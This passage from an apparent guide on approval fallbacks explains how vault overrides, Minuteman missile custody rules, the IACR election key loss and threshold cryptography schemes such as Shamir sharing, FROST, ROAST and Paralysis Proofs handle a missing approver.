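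Frequent overrides are also a reason to change the ordinary rule. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that staff need a safer normal way of doing it. Google reports that emergency grants for its most sensitive roles are "exceedingly rare", though it publishes no figures, and that it audits each one partly to avoid needing more. In Porto, changing the rule would have meant letting the doctor who ordered a genetic test read the result, if the law permitted it. An organisation can also require overrides for fewer things. The American Medical Association points out that US privacy rules don't require specific restrictions on opening patient records, and that other safeguards may create less administrative work.

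### Testing the fallback

Barrett and colleagues recommend that teams regularly test the override for any service they run. The reviewer should disconnect the vault's second custodian without warning the first, then ask the first to restore a harmless test database, at two in the morning if that is when the company expects trouble. The first custodian may find that the only person who knew the combination to the office safe left last year. The reviewer should repeat the drill with the approval server disconnected, because a fallback that runs on that server will fail with it.

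To test a timed release, the reviewer should have someone object in the last minute of the delay and check that the vault stays shut. The reviewer should also restart the server and change its clock during the delay. If setting the clock forward opens the vault, whoever administers the server can skip the delay.

The reviewer should time the drill from the first request to the moment the data are usable, and compare the result with the action's deadline. One successful drill is weak evidence that the fallback is reliable, because a fallback that fails a quarter of the time could still succeed ten times in a row.

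A reviewer can count overrides to check whether people are using the fallback only for absences. With ten requests a year and a second custodian who is unreachable 5% of the time, the company should expect one override every two years. Three or more in a year would happen by chance only about once in 87 years, so the reviewer should ask whether the custodians have stopped phoning each other. Recording the share of all vault openings that are overrides would also help. Porto would have noticed its 84% override rate within a few months by doing this.

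The company should separately count the overrides that nobody has reviewed by the deadline, because the review is the only check that replaces the second approval. A reviewer can also sign off an override without examining it, so a drill should sometimes include an override with a poor reason, such as a restore on a day when the database was working. If the head of security signs it off without a question, the reviews are not an effective check.

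The notices need a separate test. The AMA describes hospital systems in which a designated staff member tracks each override, which works only if the alert reaches that person. NIST's catalogue has one control for out-of-band channels, which are independent of the system's normal ones, and another for storing audit records on a physically separate system. The reviewer should cut off the approval server and the office network, invoke the override, and see who phones to ask about it. If nobody has called within the time a thief would need to copy the backups, the notice is too slow or uses a channel the thief could block.

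## Nuclear custody when a crew or control centre drops out

US Minuteman missile crews face the same problem as the vault, with far more at stake. A crew may stop responding because a cable has failed or because an enemy has killed them, and the system has to behave acceptably in both cases. Each launch control centre is normally responsible for ten missiles in separate underground silos. Five centres and their fifty missiles form a squadron, and any crew can send commands to any missile in its squadron.

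The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set out what crews had to do when a centre dropped out. That edition is now historical and also covers the retired Peacekeeper missile. A later public edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), amended in December 2024, applies only to the Minuteman III but keeps nearly all the provisions about missing crews. Paragraphs 14, 16 and 17 of the 1996 edition correspond to paragraphs 17, 19 and 20 of the 2023 edition.

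### Two officers, then two centres

A launch needs agreement at two levels. First, both officers in one centre must authenticate the order (check that it comes from someone entitled to give it) and then act together. In the older centres, each officer turned a key. The two locks were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The present consoles have a key and three other switches that the officers must turn at the same moment, which takes four hands.

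All this produces a single launch vote. A second vote must come from another launch control centre or an aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The distance between the locks stops one officer from acting alone. The second vote guards against both officers in a crew colluding in an unauthorised launch, or one forcing the other to help.

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), from a committee under the engineer James Fletcher, noted that the service used two people for almost any nuclear operation as a "rule of thumb". The committee suggested requiring more than two for Minuteman, which was more dangerous than a bomber because fifty missiles might launch at once. It also recommended a simple barrier to stop the two officers seeing each other during a launch, presumably to make it harder for one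 to pressure the other.

The committee also warned that calculations usually treat people's actions as independent. It thought this was wrong for people in similar surroundings, noting that hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. For example, a convincing false report of an attack might persuade all four officers in two crews at once.

### When only one centre can stop a launch

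A centre can also send an inhibit command, which cancels a launch command. Under paragraph 14 of the 1996 rules, at least two centres in a squadron had to be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. One was not enough, because the only crew able to stop a launch might be the crew attempting it. A squadron could lose three of its five centres and still meet this requirement. If it lost a fourth, the remaining crew would have the only ground vote and be the only crew able to inhibit a launch. The rules allowed two responses to this.

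One option is to make the missiles safe by locking a switch at each silo. This is slow, because somebody has to go to each one, and the silos are at least three miles apart. Maintenance workers lock the same switch whenever they enter a silo, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015). Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a Princeton researcher, describes a cruder method from the Cold War. When instruments suggested that a missile was about to launch by itself, a security team parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew aside.

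The other option is single-centre operation, under paragraph 16. The crew erases its launch codes, and the launch panel in the centre holds only the code for inhibiting a launch. The squadron's other launch panels stay at the main base under two-person control. Both officers must remain awake. The remaining crew can therefore stop a launch but cannot start one, even by breaking the rules, because the launch codes are no longer there.

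This control fails closed, which the Air Force can accept in peacetime because B, the loss from blocking a legitimate action, is small. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* counts 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, so a squadron is an eighth of that force, and it describes missile submarines as the core of America's ability to retaliate.

B rises in a crisis, and the rules change with it. At readiness levels that higher headquarters sets in advance, a single remaining centre may have working launch panels again (paragraph 17 calls this "emergency combat capability"). Two full crews must then be on duty in that centre, with at least two of the four officers awake, and both crews must authenticate an order before acting on it. This restores the number of people who must agree, but they are no longer in separate places. The two crews share a blast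 door and probably receive the same messages, so an intruder or a convincing false report could reach all four officers at once.

| What has dropped out | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| One officer, who is asleep | The other stays awake; both must be awake in certain conditions, such as an open blast door |
| Up to three of the five centres | Two centres can still monitor and inhibit, so launch codes stay in place |
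| Four of the five centres, in peacetime | The last crew gives up its launch codes, or somebody makes the missiles safe |
| Four of the five centres, at high readiness | Two crews share the last centre and may have launch codes |
| All view of a missile's status | Unless the missile had already gone into a mode that prevents launch, somebody makes it safe; a two-person team guards the silo |

### The one-vote timer

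If only one centre votes to launch, the one-vote timer is meant to give the other centres enough time to recognise the command and inhibit it, according to the 1996 rules. Those rules set a minimum of 30 minutes for most of the force and six hours for one version of Minuteman. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiast's history of the consoles, places that version in a single squadron from the mid-1990s. The 2023 edition of the rules sets a single minimum of 30 minutes and requires any crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command to begin inhibiting it at once.

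Neither edition states what happens when the timer runs out and nobody has objected. The lone vote probably takes effect, which would make this a timed release, but this is an inference. The best evidence is that the rules set a minimum length for the timer. If a lone vote simply lapsed at the end, a longer timer would only give a second rogue crew more time to join in, so a safety rule would set a maximum. The rules for single centres also take the launch codes away from a crew that nobody else can inhibit, and there would be less reason to do this if one vote could never launch a missile.

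The Air Force has described the system differently. Major Christopher Picinni, who was in charge of launch codes at a Wyoming missile base, told Wiese that a launch takes votes from two crews and that "One crew can't launch by themselves." A caption in the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* likewise describes two different votes enabling a launch. If the inference about the timer is right, these statements are true as long as another centre is working and its crew is paying attention. Picinni may have meant that, or he may have left out a wartime exception in a talk for the public.

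The protection depends on the chance that no other centre objects. Suppose each of the other four has a 5% chance of missing a lone vote within 30 minutes. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about six in a million. If a shared communications fault also cuts off all four 0.1% of the time, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. A longer timer makes independent misses less likely, but it helps with a shared fault only if somebody repairs the fault before the time runs out.

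A 30-minute delay is also about as long as a Minuteman takes to reach its target, so a lone crew could not count on launching before incoming missiles landed. If a single vote does eventually count, it is most useful to a crew that has survived an attack that killed the squadron's other crews. The six-hour version would make that crew wait longer, but it would give other crews far more time to recover from a breakdown.

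### What a commander may waive in an emergency

These rules apply in war and peace, but paragraph 4.3 of the 1996 edition let a commander depart from a particular rule in an emergency. It defined an emergency partly as people or equipment being unavailable because of an accident, a natural event or combat, so a missing crew member could count as an emergency. The 2023 edition adds hostile acts to the causes and requires the commander to report the departure as soon as practical.

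In both editions, the commander cannot waive the rule that nobody may expend a nuclear weapon without a properly authenticated order. A commander who has lost an officer to illness can deviate from the rules to guard or repair a missile, but not to launch it.

The Air Force's general two-person rule has a similar exception. *The President and the Bomb* quotes the 2013 version, which allows a breach when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, and states that war-plan exercises do not count. Without the exclusion for exercises, a crew could get used to breaking the rule while practising for the occasion when it matters most.

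The company's emergency override has a similar limit. It restores the database but doesn't display the recovery key. Such a limit works only if the custodians can handle any real emergency without the excluded action. The Air Force can accept its own limit because it has other ways to get a valid order to the missiles.

### Letting one officer sleep

Minuteman crews work long shifts underground, and the rules let one officer at a time sleep. The second approver is then asleep a few steps away and cannot see what his colleague is doing. Both officers must be awake when another safeguard is missing, for example when the blast door is open, a visitor is present, the codes may be compromised, or a protective seal is in doubt.

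Crews have not always kept to this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two cases in one year, at bases in North Dakota and Montana, in which officers deliberately left the blast door open while one of them slept. The Air Force punished both crews, and the general in charge blamed discipline rather than training. An open door is convenient for the officer who is awake and does no harm on nearly every night, so inspections are more likely than accidents to reveal the habit.

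According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years before the rules allowed it. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, wanted fewer crews to save money. Those crews would have to go on duty more often, so the command decided to let them nap. Nuclear Companion reports that the programme, Rivet Save, cut crew members by a third and shortened shifts from 36 hours to 24. The programme also removed the need for a second crew on site.

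Strategic Air Command needed another safeguard to compensate for having one officer asleep. According to its official history for 1977, as quoted by Blair, the command removed the code used to enable the missiles, or prepare them to accept a launch command, from each centre. It also installed a new panel that could enable them only after the crew entered an unlock code sent with the launch order. After that, an officer who forced his colleague to turn a key still could not launch anything without the unlock code. The Fletcher committee had recommended a similar safeguard in 1961, a separate system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived.

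Sources disagree about what protected the missiles before 1977. Blair claims that the old panel had an eight-digit lock that was always set to 00000000, that every crew knew this, and that the launch checklist required them to make sure nobody had changed it. The Air Force told Congress in a 2014 document that no crew had ever used a code of eight zeroes to enable or launch a Minuteman.

Blair supports his claim with a technical manual, as amended in June 1973, that gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the switches. He reports that the manual's launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The checklist of March 1978 does have one. However, Blair is involved in the dispute himself, and the passage he quotes from the official history doesn't mention zeroes. The denial could also be literally true under one reading of the 1973 manual. It describes turning a switch to make a "secure code"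 available for transmission, so the zeroes may have been the setting at which the panel released a stored code, rather than the code itself.

On that reading, the Air Force's sentence would be true but still misleading. If the official history is right that the enabling code was inside the centre until 1977, a crew could have enabled its missiles without hearing from anyone outside, whether the code was eight zeroes or something else. The safeguard was the second officer, who by Blair's account was often asleep.

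Rivet Save also made the crews more dependent on whoever sends the code. A crew that could enable its missiles alone could still have retaliated after an attack destroyed its superiors. Because a crew without the code has to wait for it, an enemy could hope to prevent retaliation by stopping anyone from sending it.

### When a crew stops answering

Every six hours, missile crews must answer a prompt by sending their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order. If a crew doesn't respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin listening for a launch command from an aircraft, according to Air Force Magazine, as quoted in the War Zone article. Some readers took this to mean that a crew could start a nuclear war by missing the prompt.

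The missed prompt would not cause a launch, because it changes only who can command the missile. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian whom the article quotes, points out that any other centre can answer for the silent crew. If none does, the missile still needs a valid launch code from outside to launch. Hopkins also says that no airborne command posts were in the air waiting to respond.

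Both editions of the missile safety rules mention an airborne "hold-off timer", which crews may not let reach zero until emergency procedures authorise it. Crews probably use the six-hourly prompt to keep the timer from running out, though the rules don't connect the two. The rules also cover the opposite danger, an aircraft gaining access to a missile without authorisation. If no ground centre can prevent that access, somebody has to make the missile safe.

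The aircraft has its own two-person rule. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022), the launch control switch stays off until the crew has authenticated an order. The key material is kept in two halves behind two locks, and no one person may know both combinations or hold both keys. Aircraft on alert must not wait on the ground at a base with active missiles. The rules don't explain why, but this prevents one strike from destroying both the missile base and the substitute crew.

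An adversary who silenced all five centres in a squadron would therefore remove every crew that could inhibit a launch and open a radio route to the missiles, but he would still need the codes. The aircraft's crew is like a deputy who may act only after a custodian has failed to answer, so silence alone never causes a launch.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all fifty of its missiles for about 45 minutes. The outage affected all five of the squadron's centres, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The centres take turns querying the missiles about their condition, but the queries had got out of step and jammed each other. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who blamed a centre that "didn't wait to take its turn". He later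 said the evidence pointed to a failed mechanical part.

This was a common-cause outage, in which one faulty node on a shared network disrupted all five centres. Air Force experts thought similar incidents had happened at two other bases in the late 1990s. Having five centres protects well against the loss of a building or a crew, but much less well against a fault in the network that connects them.

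The crews isolated the fault and switched all fifty missiles to one centre. All but one of the other centres soon rejoined the network. Meanwhile, security forces carrying cameras went to each silo, which took several hours. Officials said that they had found no sign of tampering, that an unauthorised launch had never been possible, and that an aircraft could have launched the missiles if the President had ordered it.

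The outage lasted longer than the 30-minute minimum for the one-vote timer. If a lone vote does take effect when the timer runs out, the timer could have expired while the other centres were unable to object. However, the Air Force may set its timers well above the minimum, and a complete breakdown would probably have blocked the vote along with the objections. The danger would come from a partial fault that let one centre's commands through and blocked everyone else's. A reviewer of any timed release should check whether a fault could let the request through while blocking objections.

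Some of the response in 2010 was fail-closed custody working as intended. When people could no longer see the missiles on a screen, they went to look at them in person. The Air Force could spend several hours on this because no launch order was pending.

### An attack on the people who give the order

The risks change when the missing approver is the President. An enemy who expected the missiles to stay in their silos without an order could try to induce an outage by killing the few people able to give one. The safeguard against unauthorised launch would then give the enemy a reason to strike first.

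Declassified American documents show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to obtain his decision. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy in a memorandum that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president.

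Advance delegation has the same weakness as any fallback triggered by silence. The commander must judge whether the President is really out of reach, and may be unable to tell a dead President from a broken cable. A person still has to decide that an attack is under way, so delegation does not fully fail open, but fewer people must agree at the moment when information is likely to be worst. Once Minuteman crews needed an unlock code from outside, a commander could use delegated authority over their missiles only if he could also supply the code.

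The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same danger, and accounts of it conflict. According to a 1993 New York Times report quoted in the War Zone article, officials would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with the top commanders failed, the system would automatically signal special rockets. David Hoffman, a journalist who published a book on the subject in 2009, described a less automatic system, in which a leader who did not want to decide on an uncertain warning could pass the decision to three duty officers in a deep bunker. If the leadership died, the officers would have to choose whether to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles.

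The two accounts disagree about whether a human makes the last decision. Few details of Perimeter are public, so an outsider can't settle the matter, though the later account draws on more years of disclosures. The accounts agree on two points that matter more for a designer: somebody has to activate the system beforehand, and a loss of contact has to coincide with signs of a real attack.

The second condition greatly reduces the chance of mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on the capital, which would certainly cut its communications, and otherwise a 1 in 100 chance that they fail by accident. A loss of communications alone would then mean an attack only about 9% of the time. If independent sensors raise a false alarm once in 1,000 times and never miss a real attack, a loss of communications and an alarm together would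 mean an attack about 99% of the time. But the two signals may not be independent. The accidental explosion of a warhead near the capital could both cut the cables and trigger the sensors. An automatic system would treat that as an attack, while Hoffman's three officers might wonder why nothing else had been hit.

Custody and retaliation therefore call for different defaults, even for the same missile. When a maintenance team can't find its second member, blocking the work keeps a missile out of service for a day, while allowing it could lead to a lost or damaged warhead. Waiting is justified at almost any value of a, the chance that the request is illegitimate. Planners of retaliation worried that an enemy could prevent it by killing the leadership, a problem that waiting can't solve. If the enemy believes this has a 90% chance of working, a fallback that lowers the figure to 10% makes retaliation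 nine times as likely in the enemy's estimate. Much of that benefit comes from deterring an attack, which works only if the enemy knows that the fallback exists. The risk of a mistaken launch lasts for as long as the fallback is switched on.

The rules for the launch aircraft set different defaults for ordinary flights and emergencies. Before an aircraft carrying launch keys takes off, its crew must install the keys and check that the circuits for erasing them work. If the circuits fail the check, an ordinary flight has to wait, but an aircraft ordered to fly under an emergency war order may take off anyway.

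## Cryptographic threshold schemes when a key holder disappears

A cryptographic key divided among several holders does not allow the discretion that the Air Force has with its missiles. When the Air Force lost contact with fifty missiles in 2010, it could send people to look at them, and a commander can depart from most of the missile safety rules in an emergency.

The company's vault has so far been software that holds the recovery key and checks for approvals before releasing it. An administrator with enough access to the server might make it skip the check. A threshold scheme removes that possibility because the complete key doesn't have to exist anywhere until enough holders combine their shares.

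### Hiding a secret in a straight line

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the standard way to divide a key. It works because two points are needed to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of Alice, Bob and Carol should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, works modulo 11. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Because 11 is prime, dividing by any number except zero has exactly one answer. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person a different point on it.

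| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bob | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Carol | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Alice and Carol can recover the secret without Bob. Between their two points, x rises by 2 and y changes from 10 to 5, so the slope is

(5 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −5/2

Modulo 11, −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6/2 = 3. Going back one step from Alice's point to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

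Alice alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose among the eleven slopes at random, Alice's share leaves every secret as likely as it was before. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, because otherwise Alice could rule out 10 as the secret. A real scheme uses a prime with dozens of digits, so nobody can guess the secret by trying every value.

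A k-of-n scheme replaces the line used when two shares are required with a curve that takes k points to determine, such as a parabola for three. Holders who are one share short learn nothing about the secret from the shares they have. A pure threshold scheme therefore fails closed when too few shares are available, and no administrator can waive the requirement because it is mathematical.

If too few shares remain to reconstruct the key, the only remedy is a backup made in advance, such as a sealed copy of each share, a spare share in a bank, or a copy of the whole key. Each backup also gives a thief another way to get at the key. If the dealer keeps the whole key on a laptop, anyone who breaks into the laptop can take it without needing any shares.

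In a 2-of-3 scheme, two holders can replace a lost third share. If Carol loses hers, Alice and Bob can recover the line and calculate her point again. If a thief might have it, they should draw a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 5, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. Carol's old share of 5 combined with Alice's new share of 1 then gives 10 instead of the secret, 7. But any two old shares still give 7, so Alice and Bob must also delete their old ones. The holders of a 2-of-2 key can't do any of this once one share is gone.

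### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost an election result in this way in 2025. It scheduled voting for three directors and four officers from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). Members voted through Helios, an electronic system that lets voters verify the election cryptographically. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, acted as trustees, and each held a portion of the key needed to decrypt the result.

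All three trustees had to contribute. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, quotes the association's reason, which was to stop any two trustees from colluding to "determine the outcome of an election or the contents of individual votes". "Determine" presumably means "find out", since the key decrypts ballots and doesn't alter them. If two trustees had been enough, a dishonest pair could have learned how their colleagues voted, or seen who was ahead while voting was still open. heise online's *WTF* observes that cryptographers evidently considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

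One trustee then permanently lost his private key, so he could not compute his part of the decryption. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies him as Yung. The other two trustees still had their keys, but the association announced that it was technically impossible to obtain or verify the result, and annulled the election.

The association immediately opened a new vote. Turner reports that it was to run from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. Any two of the three trustees could now decrypt the result, and the association promised clearer written procedures for looking after the keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. Abdalla's post was one of the seven up for election, but under the new rule he could not read the votes or block the count without another trustee's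 help.

The second vote seems to have produced a result. The presidency was one of the posts up for election, and in March 2026 RSAC (2026), which runs a large security conference, quoted Allison Bishop as the association's president. She had been vice-president in 2025.

Moving to 2-of-3 made the ballots easier to expose, and rerunning an election can't make a leaked ballot secret again. The change can still be right if lost keys are much more common than collusion. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election and a 1% chance of being willing to collude, all independently. The new rule lowers the chance of an unreadable result from 5.9% to 0.12%, and raises the chance that enough trustees would collude from 0.0001% to about 0.03%. On those figures, 3-of-3 would be better only if a leak were more than about 190 times as bad as a rerun.

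The old rule also let any trustee annul the election by claiming to have lost a key. If the last trustee to contribute can see what the others have submitted, he can work out the result privately and then decide whether to claim that his key is lost. The association called the 2025 loss an honest mistake, but an election rule should not depend on a trustee being honest about a loss that nobody else can check. Under 2-of-3, a single trustee's claim can no longer annul the election.

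To catch early losses, the committee can ask each trustee to help decrypt a test ballot before voting opens. If a key is missing, the committee can generate a new set with little effort. Once members have encrypted their votes under the old key, a failed test only lets the committee start the rerun sooner. The association was lucky that it could ask its members to vote again, whereas a company that had encrypted its only backup under a 3-of-3 key could not recover that backup after losing one of the keys.

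### One silent signer among several

A holder who still has her share can also stall a threshold scheme. Many keys are used to sign messages, such as bitcoin payments, rather than to decrypt them. In threshold signing, the holders use their shares to produce one signature together without ever assembling the key. If the others have already started a session with a signer whose laptop is asleep, she can hold them up.

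The problem is easiest to see in FROST, a signing protocol that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020. Each signer first generates one-time random numbers and sends a coordinator a commitment, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The coordinator then chooses k signers and sends them the message and a list of their k commitments. Each chosen signer uses her key share and the list to compute her part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

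Every part depends on the whole list, which stops an attacker from combining parts made in different sessions. For the same reason, if one chosen signer goes silent after sending her commitment, the other parts are useless. The coordinator can't add a substitute and has to start again with a new list.

Retrying with randomly chosen signers works badly when several signers are disruptive. With a 3-of-5 key and two disruptive signers, only one of the ten possible groups of three will finish signing. With a 67-of-100 key and 33 disruptive signers, only one group in about 3 × 10²⁶ will. The coordinator could set a deadline and exclude anyone who misses it, but a short deadline excludes honest people with slow connections, and a long one lets every disruptive signer waste that much time.

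ROAST, which Tim Ruffing and colleagues published in 2022, solves this without deadlines. The coordinator keeps a list of signers who have no outstanding request from it. As soon as the list has k signers, the coordinator starts a session with them and takes them off the list. A signer returns to the list only by sending a valid part of the signature, along with a fresh commitment for the next session. The coordinator excludes anyone who sends an invalid part. A disruptive signer can therefore spoil only one session.

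Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve hold a 3-of-5 key, and Dan and Eve never complete a signing session. The coordinator starts a session with Alice, Bob and Dan, and Dan goes silent. Alice answers and rejoins Carol and Eve on the list of available signers, so the coordinator starts a second session with those three. Eve goes silent too. Once Alice, Bob and Carol have all answered, the coordinator starts a third session with them, and it succeeds.

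A k-of-n key remains usable only if at most n − k signers are disruptive, and each of them can spoil only one session. ROAST therefore needs at most n − k + 1 sessions, which is 3 for a 3-of-5 key and 34 for a 67-of-100 key. The coordinator must also keep working. If no single machine is reliable enough, several signers can each run a coordinator in parallel.

ROAST does not replace a missing share. Fewer than k cooperative signers still can't sign, and for a 2-of-2 or 3-of-3 key the formula allows only one session, so every signer must respond. The protocol does guarantee that a 3-of-5 key works whenever three honest signers are reachable. Without a robust protocol, two disruptive signers could stall three honest ones, so the availability figures for k-of-n rules are too optimistic.

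NIST was still collecting proposals for threshold schemes in March 2025, when it issued the second draft of its call for them. The call invites cryptographers to submit threshold versions of signing, decryption and other operations for public analysis. A company buying a threshold signing product should ask the vendor what happens when a signer drops out halfway through signing, and check the answer by disconnecting a signer at that point.

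### Giving a missing holder a chance to answer

Even with robust signing, a 3-of-3 key becomes unusable if one holder dies. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the 3-of-3 rule while everybody is present and lowering it only when one holder demonstrably fails to respond. They call the evidence of that failure a Paralysis Proof. The other holders accuse her of being absent, and she has a fixed time to answer on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The 3-of-3 rule stays in place if she answers; otherwise, the remaining two can act without her.

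The paper's Bitcoin version uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor that should keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The paper uses Intel's version and calls the sealed program an enclave. In its example, three players jointly own 5,000 bitcoins. Either all three of their signatures or the enclave's signature can move the money. The enclave normally signs only when all three ask it to. If every enclave breaks down, the three can still spend the money with their own keys.

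Suppose Alice stops answering. Bob and Carol ask the enclave to remove her, and it produces two signed transactions at once.

The first transaction creates a "life signal", a payment of 0.00001 bitcoin that Alice can spend at any time with her own key. For this accusation, the enclave makes a one-time key that can also spend the payment, but only after 144 more blocks have joined the blockchain. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so this takes roughly a day.

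The second transaction spends the life signal and the 5,000 bitcoins together and puts the money under a new rule that requires only Bob and Carol. Since it needs the life signal, it can't take effect until the 144 blocks have passed. If Alice spends the life signal first, the second transaction can no longer spend it, and the network will permanently reject the transaction.

Bob and Carol gain nothing by delaying, because the 144-block wait doesn't start until they broadcast the first transaction, and Alice stays in until they broadcast the second. The one-time key matters because an earlier accusation might have gone unanswered without anyone completing the removal. A new accusation has to create a new life signal, which gives Alice a full day to respond from the moment the signal appears.

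The paper describes this as lowering 3-of-3 to 2-of-3. But in the Bitcoin example, the two who must agree afterwards are specifically Bob and Carol, and Alice's key no longer counts if she comes back. The formal model assumes that an incapacitated holder stays incapacitated, which isn't true of someone who spends two days in hospital. A 144-block delay would still exclude her as if she had lost her key for good.

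Zhang and colleagues tested both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. In one run, a falsely accused user answered within the delay and kept her place. In the other, the system took about 24 hours to remove a user who had disappeared. The tests confirm that the transactions work as designed, but the users were simulated, so the tests don't measure how often a real holder would notice an accusation in time.

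The delay is adjustable, and a group of friends might prefer 4,320 blocks, or about 30 days. A designer could also let Alice name someone else who can answer for her. A thief who stole that person's key could keep Alice from being removed but couldn't spend the money. As with any timed release, Alice could start ignoring the notices after repeated false alarms. An accusation costs well under a dollar in fees at 2019 prices, about as much as dismissing one.

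The paper's three-holder policy can also remove a second holder, leaving one person in control, which protects the money if two keys are lost. But one dishonest holder could then take everything by accusing the other two in turn, if he could keep each of them off the blockchain for a day. Owners who worry more about such a theft than about two holders dying can leave out the second removal.

### Why a timer in trusted hardware isn't enough

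Zhang and colleagues show that a simpler design fails in three ways. In that design, the enclave would hold the only key, send Alice a challenge, start a timer and remove her if she didn't answer within a day.

The first weakness is that an enclave depends on its host computer to store its records. Someone the enclave has removed could restore a copy saved before her removal and regain her vote. The host also controls the enclave's network connection, which is the only channel Alice can use to answer an accusation that she is unavailable. If the host belongs to Bob, he has another way to induce an outage, because he can accuse Alice and then block her reply so that she is removed.

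Sending the challenge and the reply through a blockchain solves both of those problems, but the enclave still has no reliable clock, because the host can delay messages from its timer. The enclave can verify that at least a certain amount of time has passed, but not how much more. Bob could therefore build a private copy of the blockchain that omits Alice's reply and give that to the enclave. With 1% of the network's computing power, he would need about 100 days to produce 144 blocks at the normal difficulty, but the enclave couldn't detect that they had taken 100 days instead of one.

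The two-transaction design avoids this because the Bitcoin network enforces the delay, so the enclave doesn't need to know the time. The enclave signs the transactions without reading the blockchain. If Bob builds a private copy of the blockchain, the second transaction becomes valid only on that copy. To move the real money, he would have to get the rest of the network to accept his copy, which means producing blocks faster than everyone else for about a day. The enclave also keeps no list of current holders, so restoring an old copy of the enclave gives no advantage.

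### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee that nobody can falsely remove a live holder assumes that Alice can get a message into the blockchain within the challenge period, whatever her accusers do. Many independent computers relay Bitcoin transactions, so Bob can't stop her by attacking a single server. But he could cut off her internet access, steal her phone or wait until she is at sea. So s, the chance that an attacker can silence her for long enough, is above zero, though the blockchain makes it much lower than it would be with one approval server.

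The design also assumes that the hardware keeps the enclave's key secret. That key can move all 5,000 bitcoins, so a thief who extracted it would need none of the holders' keys. The paper acknowledges that researchers had already found ways to extract data from Intel's enclaves by observing side effects of their calculations. It argues that its enclave is easier to defend than most, because after setup the program uses the key only for signing.

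The paper recommends giving each holder an enclave with a copy of the master key, to protect against one machine breaking down. But every holder then has the key inside a computer on his own desk, where he can attack it for as long as he likes.

Zhang and colleagues offer a safer variant for groups that only need to withstand the loss of one key. It uses a 3-of-4 key in which each person holds one share and the enclave holds the fourth, which it contributes only after a Paralysis Proof. A thief who extracts the enclave's share still needs the shares of two people, so broken hardware at worst weakens the 3-of-3 rule to 2-of-3, rather than letting one thief take the whole fund. This seems the better choice for most groups of three, since losing two keys at once should be rare.

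On Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts, the scheme needs no trusted hardware. The paper's version is a 156-line contract that keeps the list of holders, records accusations and removes anyone who doesn't answer. It also publishes a log entry for each accusation so that a holder's software can watch for them. But the owners must trust the program. A bug in a widely used Ethereum wallet froze about $150 million, even though no holder had lost a key.

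Both versions depend on the signatures that protect the blockchain itself. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a statement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anyone who learned to calculate private keys from public ones could sign for all three holders, regardless of how many had to agree.

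### When lowering the threshold takes away a live holder's say

Even after proving that someone is absent, the group still has to decide what the new rule should be. Suppose four people hold a key and a majority, three of them, must agree. If one disappears, it seems natural to require a majority of the remaining three, which is two.

Zhang and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold from three holders to two while the fourth is missing takes away each remaining holder's veto. The old rule requires all three to approve a payment, so any of them can stop it, whereas the new rule lets two approve it over the third's objection. Two holders who wanted to do that would have a reason to make the fourth disappear, or to wait until she did.

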